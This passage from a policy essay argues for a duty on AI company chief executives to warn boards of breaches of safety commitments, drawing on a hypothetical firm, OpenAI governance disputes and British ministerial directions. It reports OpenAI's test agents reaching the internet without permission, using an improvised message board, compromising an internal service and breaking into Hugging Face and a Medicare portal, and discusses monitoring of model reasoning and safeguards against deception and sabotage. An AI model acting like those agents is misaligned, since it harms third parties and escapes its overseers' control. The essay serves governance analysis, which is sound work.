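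SB 53 already requires an anonymous channel through which some employees can reach the board. Safety staff can use it to report violations of the law as well as catastrophic dangers, so Larkfield's breach of its framework could qualify. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It need not share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

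That last rule is sensible, but the timetable is too slow for Larkfield. The head of safety could file a report on 9 March, and the company could lawfully wait until after the release to pass it to the directors. The report might not stay anonymous for long either, because only a few people knew the plan and one of them had already objected to it.

#### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. In August, Balesni and some colleagues had proposed that AI companies agree not to build models whose written reasoning people can't inspect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that appears in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni said he discussed the proposal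 with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared it, without company secrets, with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

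OpenAI has stood by its claim that the three safety researchers it fired mishandled sensitive information. Financial Express's *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a 9 October statement in which the company's research leaders wrote that the firings were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also claimed the investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond anything the researchers had described publicly. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of the messaging app, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

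The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI said it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He claims that the researchers lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

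Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email, although she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access. She said she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information.

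On 8 October, safety researchers fired by OpenAI published a letter to its board members, its Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory groups. They asked the company to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the researchers also wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI's research leaders agreed that monitoring needed a commitment from the whole industry and said that the company was finalising contracts with assessors.

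OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The dispute was about information and model designs, and neither side describes it as a warning about a plan to break a safety commitment. It is still useful to anyone designing a duty to warn. On OpenAI's account, three experienced researchers broke rules on outside contacts that the company considered clear. But if the researchers are right, a company can remove awkward safety staff by citing its confidentiality policy, and the staff can't easily prove that this was a pretext.

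A statutory duty could help in both situations by naming the people who must receive the warning. At present, a whistleblower's legal protection depends heavily on whom they tell. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI says that California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside their company. He knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. So Larkfield's head of safety would be safer telling the directors, rather than the outside testers, that the chief executive had cut the testers' time short.

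A duty on every employee who knew about the plan would be a mistake. Each might assume someone else had given the warning, and junior staff would risk a penalty for staying silent about a decision they only half understood. The duty should fall on one named person, and everyone else should have a protected way to raise concerns with that person or the board.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

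On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. These evaluators might seem well suited to the duty to warn because they understand safety tests, can see much of the company's work and work for a separate employer.

Anthropic has gone further so far. It began giving a team from METR "employee-like access" in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which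 METR may question in public.

Other evaluators have less freedom under Anthropic's three-tier system. Those on the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, started on that tier.

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is encouraging evidence of METR's independence. But the review came out on 5 November, more than two months after Anthropic's report, and a review that took that long would be no use to directors with a release due in a week.

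OpenAI announced its embedded assessment programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the company's alignment tests, and a team that leaves after six weeks can't check whether the next release breaks a safety commitment.

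Critics mostly complain that assessors have too little contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These details come from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that this work has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but concluded they fell short of Altman's pledge.

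Under terms like these, Larkfield's head of safety might be unable to tell the evaluators about the early release without the company finding out. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which is a safeguard for its reports, but this right doesn't oblige it to warn the board before a release. A developer could add that duty to the contract by requiring evaluators to write to the directors within one business day of learning of a planned breach.

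Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature because companies rarely make structured claims about risk that outsiders could check. This is a serious problem for judging whether a model is safe. It matters less for Larkfield's promise, since any evaluator could see that the release is on 16 March, ten days before testing ends on 26 March.

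The company still chooses its evaluators and can decline to renew the contract of one that causes trouble. ARI has suggested ways to reduce this pressure on the private verifiers in its blueprint. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, no verifier could get more than a fixed share of its revenue from one developer, and verifiers would rotate. ARI would also have government examiners supervise the largest developers continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks. If an examiner already knew about Larkfield's plan, the duty's second step, warning the regulator, would be largely unnecessary.

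### If the chief executive claims not to have known

The table compares the candidates in the week of 9 March, assuming that Larkfield is a listed company and adopts no special protections.

| Candidate | Likely to know before the release? | Who can remove them? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | No | The audit committee, with a public announcement |
| In-house lawyer | Yes, if the chief executive asks for advice | The general counsel or the chief executive |
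| Head of safety | Yes | The chief executive |
| Internal auditor | Only if a colleague calls | Usually the board or its audit committee |
| Employee on the testing team | Yes | The employee's managers |
| Embedded evaluator | Perhaps, depending on access | The company, by ending the contract |

The people most likely to know that a company is about to break a safety commitment are also the easiest for the chief executive to remove. The best of these candidates is a head of safety with the job security of an auditor, because providing that security would be simpler than getting an auditor to know the company as well as the head of safety does.

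But moving the duty entirely to that officer would give the chief executive a new excuse. At Larkfield, the chief executive could plan the release in phone calls with the sales team and tell the head of safety only that "timelines are under review". If the release later caused harm, the chief executive could point out that the officer responsible for warnings had never sent one. The directors could say the same, having taken the officer's silence as a sign that all was well when the officer didn't know about the plan.

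Congress faced a similar problem after Enron, and in 2002 it made chief executives and chief financial officers certify their companies' annual and quarterly reports. They must also certify that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving management, however small. The auditors still have their own duties, but a chief executive who hides such a fraud from them has signed a false statement.

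An AI law could divide the work in the same way. The chief executive would still have to warn the board and would also have to tell the safety officer about any plan that might conflict with a commitment. The officer would have a backup duty like the auditor's under Section 10A, and would write to the directors if no copy of the chief executive's warning arrived within one business day. At Larkfield, the head of safety learned of the plan on Tuesday 9 March, so the copy would be due by the end of Wednesday. The chief executive's letter wasn't ready until Thursday, so the directors would have heard from the head of safety first.

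## Whether chief executives would warn against their own plans

A backup letter from the head of safety matters only if the chief executive doesn't write first. No AI developer appears to have worked under a duty to warn its board and then a regulator, so there is no direct record of how often chief executives would do so. The closest evidence comes from British government departments, where senior officials have objected in writing to ministers' spending plans for decades, and from former OpenAI directors' testimony about what the chief executive did not tell them.

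### Ministerial directions

The most senior official in a British department, usually called the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers to Parliament for its spending. Under the procedure set out in the government's collection *Ministerial Directions*, accounting officers should routinely check significant proposals against the same four Treasury standards that academy heads apply: regularity, propriety, value for money and feasibility. They should raise any problem with the minister. If the minister still wants a plan that doesn't meet the standards, the officer should ask for a formal written direction. Once the minister gives it, the official carries out the plan and the minister bears responsibility for it, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank.

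Officials therefore have a selfish reason to object. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, told Civil Service World that the official and the minister have a long and vigorous argument, in which the official's aim is to get a document that offers protection in front of a parliamentary committee.

Even so, directions are rare. Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament's proceedings, lists 26 between 1990 and July 2000, with never more than five in a year. That count may be too low because, according to Hansard (1999), until December 1994 departments had to tell the Treasury only about directions on propriety and regularity, not those on value for money. The Institute for Government counted 55 from 1990 to early 2015, and the total had reached 89 when Prospect wrote about directions during the pandemic.

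Ministers gave 19 of those directions in 2020 alone, up from an average of fewer than three a year over the previous decade. Most of the 19 concerned support for businesses during the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (2021). Officials could not show that the schemes would be good value, and ministers went ahead anyway. That was defensible in an emergency, so a direction doesn't prove that anybody behaved badly. An AI company's board might also sometimes have a good reason to override a warning.

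The low number of directions before 2020 has two possible explanations. According to the Institute for Government (2021), ministers who hear that a policy may be poor value or unworkable normally choose something else. If so, most successful warnings do not appear in the count. But some officials have probably also withheld objections that they should have put in writing. Prospect notes that asking for a direction may be "career limiting", and that the National Audit Office, which audits central government, is thought to want more of them.

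#### Pergau and Kids Company

In the Pergau case, Britain helped pay for a hydroelectric dam in Malaysia. Tim Lankester, the accounting officer of the government's overseas aid department, advised in February 1991 against spending £234 million of aid on it, because Malaysia could get electricity more cheaply in other ways. Margaret Thatcher had already made Malaysia an offer as prime minister, and the Foreign Secretary, Douglas Hurd, thought withdrawing it would damage Britain's credibility. Lankester asked for a written direction, and Hurd gave him one in July.

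Lankester's warning did not stop the dam, and the public learned of his objection only after the National Audit Office reported on the project in October 1993. A campaign group then went to court, and in November 1994 the High Court ruled the funding unlawful because the law allowed aid only for sound development projects. Lankester had objected to the economics and had not argued that the plan was illegal, but his advice left a record that officials had told the minister how weak the economic case was. The month after the ruling, the Treasury began to require notice of value-for-money directions.

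Kids Company was a London charity for vulnerable children that had received more than £40 million of public money. In June 2015 Richard Heaton, the accounting officer of the Cabinet Office, objected to giving it another £3 million to reorganise itself. Two ministers, Oliver Letwin and Matthew Hancock, directed him to pay. The charity received the money on 30 July and closed on 5 August.

This time the public could read about the objection the same summer, and it was clear at once who had made the decision. But the charity still got the money. Officials had worried about its finances for years before anyone gave a formal warning by asking for a direction.

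Pergau and Kids Company are famous because the ministers went ahead and the results were bad. A minister who dropped a bad plan after an official privately objected would not cause a scandal, so these two cases don't show that warnings never change decisions. They do show that officials will put an unwelcome objection in writing, even when it could make the prime minister break a promise.

The Lankester and Heaton cases don't show that people will object to their own plans. Neither of them had proposed the spending, and each was safer after writing than before. Larkfield's chief executive wants the early release and would gain nothing by writing that it breaks a promise.

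The British procedure does address worries about secrecy, though. Since 2011 the government's default has been to publish directions. When one has to stay confidential, the accounting officer sends it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees, with the reasons and an estimate of when it can be published, according to a Treasury answer on Parallel Parliament. A chief executive could send a regulator a warning about untested cyberattack abilities on the same terms.

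### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who was then on the nonprofit's board, testified in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026 that the directors learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She described the launch as part of a pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight. In the case, Elon Musk accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the organisation's charitable purpose.

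The ChatGPT launch is the best-known example but not the most relevant one. OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and built it on a model from a series that developers could already use, so Altman could reasonably have thought the launch broke no promise. In that case, the two-step duty would not have required a letter. A board that doesn't know about a launch of that size plainly isn't being told enough, but a duty limited to broken commitments might not have helped it.

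Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified that Altman once told the board that three variants of ChatGPT had been through the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. According to Courthouse News, she testified that only one had. She said smaller interactions like this had made her doubt whether she could trust him.

The journalist Keach Hagey describes a related episode in her 2025 book about Altman. In late 2022 Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the required approval from the companies' joint safety board. Nobody told OpenAI's independent directors about the test during a board meeting that lasted several hours. One director learned of it from an employee in a corridor on the way home. The model had already reached the public, so a warning at the meeting would have been late, but the directors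 could at least have asked how the approval had been missed.

In a third allegation, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a later model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reports that David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said no board could accept such conduct. But Schizer assumed that Molo's account was true, so his opinion can't confirm it.

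#### The dismissal, the return and Altman's side

On 17 November 2023 four of the board's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They gave the public no examples. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the company had agreed to take Altman back under a new board that did not include Toner or McCauley.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, but not the full report. The firm concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the earlier directors, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

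Altman has never accepted that he deceived the directors. When Molo told him in court that people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to hurt a competitor of his own AI company. Toner and McCauley had voted to dismiss Altman and had reason to defend that decision.

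Their account has some support from inside the company, however. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* describes recorded testimony from Mira Murati, the technology chief who briefly replaced Altman. She said she was concerned about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he was at times deceptive with her and others.

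Written warnings could seem useful both to someone who believes WilmerHale and to someone who believes McCauley. In 2023 the directors relied on memories of conversations. When employees demanded to know what Altman had done, the directors had only a general complaint about candour and no document to support it. If Altman had been required to write down which reviews each model had passed, the directors would have had either accurate information or a signed statement that was wrong. If the allegations were unfair, a written record would have helped Altman too.

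The episode also weakens one argument for relying on company law, that directors can dismiss a chief executive who hides things from them. OpenAI's directors tried this, but their chief executive was reinstated within a week.

### Warning signs before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had a different kind of trouble in the summer of 2026. According to its own documents, staff saw parts of a problem, but senior people did not connect them. The main dates come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

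| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity, which responders traced to a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
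| 5 July | A second alert, after an outage, and signs that an internal service was seriously compromised | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and added protections |
| 7 July | — | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 11 to 13 July | — | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public statement of the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
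| 19 and 20 July | A third alert, then evidence connecting it to Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

On 17 July, four days after its agents had finished breaking into Hugging Face, OpenAI contacted the company as a possible victim. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had already brought in the FBI by the time the two companies shared what they knew.

OpenAI had 46 days from the first observations to the start of the breach, and two weeks from the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI mostly agrees. It wrote in the report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In a blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it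 wrote "should have".

Hindsight makes the decisions look worse. On 27 June the responders had an odd alert from a test that was supposed to make agents attack software, and they didn't know that agents would later reach another company's servers. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to excuse, because by then staff had found a serious compromise and spent two days repairing it. The repairs dealt with the weaknesses they knew about, but nobody seems to have asked other teams, including the one that had noticed the message board in May, whether they had seen similar behaviour.

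OpenAI was also reorganising its safety staff at the time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told colleagues in early July that he was leaving, and the safety teams moved under the head of alignment. In a memo about the change, the chief research officer, Mark Chen, wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had made it harder than ever to coordinate on safety, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). There is no evidence that the reorganisation caused the breach. But Chen was describing the same problem the July responders had, that one part of the company didn't know what another knew.

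#### What the board committee knew

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee heard about any of this before the breach. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners who opposed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, asked the company to disclose how it had kept the committee informed of the earlier incidents. The group also argues that the hack was foreseeable and avoidable, which is more than OpenAI has admitted.

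OpenAI told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee was by then overseeing its review of the breach. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in May that it had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. So the committee might well have acted on a warning given on 6 July, although its members are part-time and the tests were due to resume the next day.

Independent investigators can't account for the missing weeks because, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That excludes the observations in May, the advice of 27 June and most of the work on 5 and 6 July. Their joint report is valuable on how the agents behaved, but it wasn't meant to establish which people knew what.

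The published dates don't show that Altman knew of the warning signs. OpenAI's report describes regular updates to executive leadership once staff had identified the scope of the activity. If he first heard of the warning signs on 20 July, a duty to warn the board about plans he knew to be dangerous would not have required him to send a letter in June.

#### The Medicare portal

A later discovery took longer to reach the government. In August 2026, OpenAI learned about its agents' activity on a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme that mainly serves older people. It told the government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later.

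Some delay may have been reasonable. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes OpenAI going back through months of agent activity and notifying the organisations affected, and OpenAI would have wanted to be sure of its facts. But Hugging Face had shown only weeks earlier why an affected organisation needs to hear quickly. An organisation told sooner could have checked its own systems while OpenAI finished its investigation.

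The two-step duty fits this case poorly. The agents had already acted, so the chief executive had no plan to warn the directors about and no vote to wait for. A company-wide deadline, such as the 72 hours in the FRONTIER Act bill, would be a better remedy if it covered incidents in which nobody was hurt.

### Silence, ignorance and disagreement about the rule

A chief executive can fail to warn the board for three reasons: they know that a plan breaks a commitment and deliberately keep quiet, they don't know the facts, or they know the facts but don't think they conflict with anything the company promised. A personal duty to warn works well only in the first case.

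#### An executive who knew

McCauley's account of the three variants would be relevant here if Altman knew that two of them had not been reviewed. The test in India would also be relevant if he knew during the board meeting that approval was missing. Larkfield's case is certainly relevant, because its chief executive knew from 9 March that the release would come before the end of testing.

The duty would make silence riskier for such people. At present Larkfield's chief executive can say nothing until 30 March and argue later that launch dates were a matter for management. Under the duty, failing to send a letter would be a breach, and an investigator would need to show only when the decision was made and that no letter was on file. Some chief executives would send the warning for that reason alone.

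The penalty has to be large enough to matter, though. A $1 million fine is 0.1% of the wealth of someone with $1 billion in shares. A ban on running a frontier developer, or the loss of a year's share awards, would be much harder to ignore. Congress set a maximum penalty of $5 million and 20 years in prison for chief executives who wilfully certify false accounts.

Severe penalties don't guarantee a conviction. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under that law. Five of his former finance chiefs had admitted their part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion and testified that he knew about it. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him. A prosecutor who had to prove what Larkfield's chief executive knew about unfinished tests might have even less evidence.

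Signed statements make this easier. Before each release, the chief executive could sign a one-page list of the tests the company had promised, with the date each one finished. At Larkfield, the chief executive would have had to leave the date for the cyberattack tests blank, which would have alerted the directors, or invent one, which the testers could have disproved with one email. The list would also have settled the argument about the three variants, because each would have needed its own line. Completing it would take an honest company very little effort.

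#### An executive who did not know

Neither the British procedure nor the two-step duty helps if the person who has to write the warning never gets the information. That seems to have happened in the Hugging Face case, at least with Altman. A harsh penalty could make this worse, because if the law punishes only executives who knew, a cautious lawyer will advise the chief executive not to ask.

So the duty to warn would need a duty to inquire. British accounting officers already have one, since they must check major proposals even when no one has complained. Since April 2017 they have also had to formally assess every project in the government's portfolio of major projects at a fixed stage in its planning, so an official who skipped an assessment could hardly plead ignorance afterwards.

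At an AI developer, the inquiry could be short. Before a release, and before restarting tests after a serious security incident, the chief executive would have to ask the heads of safety, security and research in writing whether they or their teams know of anything that departs from the company's commitments, or that they can't explain. Each would reply in writing, and the replies would go to the board with the signed list.

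If OpenAI had done this on 6 July, there is a fair chance the question would have reached the team that saw the message board in May. The tests might then have stayed off for more than two days. This is only a plausible guess, because a busy research head might have answered without asking anyone. But it would have taken only a few emails, and there were still five days before the breach.

OpenAI's remedies are narrower and faster. Its monitoring system now alerts researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. These measures would probably do more to prevent another breach than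 any letter to directors, who can't respond in 30 minutes, but they don't ensure that the board learns how often the alarms go off.

An inquiry also depends on honest answers from staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the breach, although the company did not link the dismissals to the breach. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that employees were now guessing where the line was. A law that created a duty to inquire should therefore protect those who answer.

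#### An executive who saw no conflict

The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo has two possible readings. If Altman knew that the model needed a review and told people that it didn't, he was hiding a breach. If he believed that it needed no review, perhaps because it resembled a model that had already passed one, he would have seen nothing to warn about. In either case, the duty would not have led him to send a warning unless somebody else could challenge his claim that the model needed no review.

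Larkfield's chief executive has a similar way out. The framework promises that outside testers will "finish their work", and the chief executive might decide this meant only the biological and chemical tests, which were the ones the company worried about when it wrote the promise. People who badly want to launch a product can sincerely believe this sort of thing.

Heavier penalties would not prevent honest mistakes. They would mostly encourage executives to report everything, leaving the regulator to sort through it. A signed list helps a little, because it forces the executive to state which tests count. A lower threshold would help more. The old rule for privately run English colleges applied when a plan merely appeared to break the conditions, so an officer could not avoid the rule by privately deciding that it didn't.

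The best protection is to let someone besides the chief executive also judge whether a plan conflicts with a safety commitment. If the head of safety thinks the commitment covers cyberattack tests and the chief executive disagrees, the directors should hear both opinions and decide. The chief executive could still argue the point but could not keep the disagreement from the board by staying silent.

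The head of safety also gives the chief executive the strongest reason to write a warning. If Larkfield's chief executive knows on 9 March that the head of safety will tell the directors by Thursday anyway, keeping quiet gains two days at most and looks terrible afterwards. British officials write because a ministerial direction protects them, but an AI law can't safely offer that protection to an executive who wants to break the promise, since doing so would reward the breach.

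## Which commitments are definite enough to trigger a warning

Larkfield's promise at least comes with a testing schedule, although its chief executive can dispute what it means for outside testers to "finish their work". Many real promises are vaguer, and a chief executive can't warn the board that a plan breaks a promise the company never clearly made. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found many elements missing or under-specified. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

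### Fixed promises, judgements and aims

OpenAI has two safety frameworks. The Preparedness Framework, whose current version dates from April 2025, is its own policy on when a model is safe to release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, added in May 2026, is the document OpenAI uses to comply with California's SB 53 and the European code. OpenAI also has a charter, and it made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in 2025. The table lists five commitments from these documents and one from Anthropic's prospectus.

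| Commitment | Where it appears | Type | Could a chief executive know that a plan conflicts with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Frontier Governance Framework | Fixed promise | Yes, unless it is unclear whether a change is "material" |
| Appoint a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, within a year | Restructuring agreements | Fixed promise | Yes, well before the deadline |
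| Don't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels | Frontier Governance Framework | Company's judgement | Only if the company has already judged the risk unacceptable |
| Stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-minded project that is close to building AGI first | OpenAI's charter | Company's judgement | Rarely |
| Keep the framework "state-of-the-art" | Frontier Governance Framework | Aim | Hardly ever |
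| Develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit | Anthropic's corporate purpose | Aim | Hardly ever |

A commitment with a fixed deadline allows an early warning. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. In September it had not named one, and the two directors it had added in July sat on both boards, as Not For Private Gain pointed out. A chief executive with no candidate in September could have warned the board a month before the deadline.

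For some fixed promises, the chief executive can tell whether the company kept its word but outsiders can't. OpenAI promised to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year and "potentially" update it. Seventeen months after the last update, the text was unchanged. OpenAI may have missed the review, or held one and decided to change nothing. Outsiders can't tell which, but the chief executive could find out by asking.

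The promise about acceptable risk is much harder to use as a trigger. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold partly by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". An executive who wants to release a model can usually reach a judgement that permits it, and then has no breach to report. But OpenAI also promises to document why it considers the risk acceptable, drawing on recommendations from its internal Safety Advisory Group. A duty to warn could apply whenever that document is missing or the advisory group disagrees with it, so the chief executive would not have to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

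The charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a rival that shares its values, takes safety seriously and is close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work). This promise is less definite than it sounds, because OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival met those conditions. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that it still accepts the commitment and to describe how it would carry it out.

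Some sentences in a framework do not commit the company to anything. For example, OpenAI writes in the Frontier Governance Framework that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and even a plan to consult nobody would be consistent with that.

A duty to warn could still cover a vague assurance when a plan would remove the promised safeguard altogether. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company assured the public that its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight. What counts as constant oversight is debatable, but OpenAI has acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. An executive who knew that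 wouldn't need a precise definition to see that it conflicted with the assurance.

### The Midas Project's complaints against OpenAI

In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, claimed that this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that a model needed these safeguards only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex did not (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

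OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The facts were in dispute too. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and its experts' opinions. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

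OpenAI's chief executive could have sincerely believed that this release kept the promise. In that case, a duty that covered only known breaches would not have required a letter. But OpenAI saw the need for a clarification early enough to include one in the safety report. The chief executive could usefully have told the directors then that the release depended on a reading of the framework that others might reject.

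The second complaint came in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out tiers of risk for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework instead, but the Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control.

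This dispute looks easier to settle, because anyone can search a published report for the tiers. OpenAI still has some room to argue, because it wrote that it would estimate risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and described most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It also promised to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches, but didn't say that these would include the tier. A prosecutor could reply that it is hard to see why tiers were impracticable for three releases in a row.

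Not For Private Gain describes a clearer conflict. OpenAI had left safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities out of the Preparedness Framework because it intended to update the document before any model became that capable. On 18 August it announced that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and that it would revise the framework. It then gave Astra the critical rating for cybersecurity without having made the update. The chief executive therefore knew by 18 August that the model might reach that level before the framework was updated, much as Larkfield's release would come ahead of its tests.

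No court appears to have ruled on either of the Midas Project's complaints. In February the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. When it sued OpenAI on 16 November, its claims were for unfair competition and public nuisance over the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not covered that breach. OpenAI said the state seemed to be singling it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That suit was also undecided when IBTimes UK reported on it in *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

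### Whether companies would promise less

Larkfield's chief executive has to write to a regulator only because the company promised that testers "will" finish. A serious objection is that Larkfield's lawyers would soon notice this and could remove the duty by changing "will" to "may". Developers do revise their frameworks, and two made large changes in 2026.

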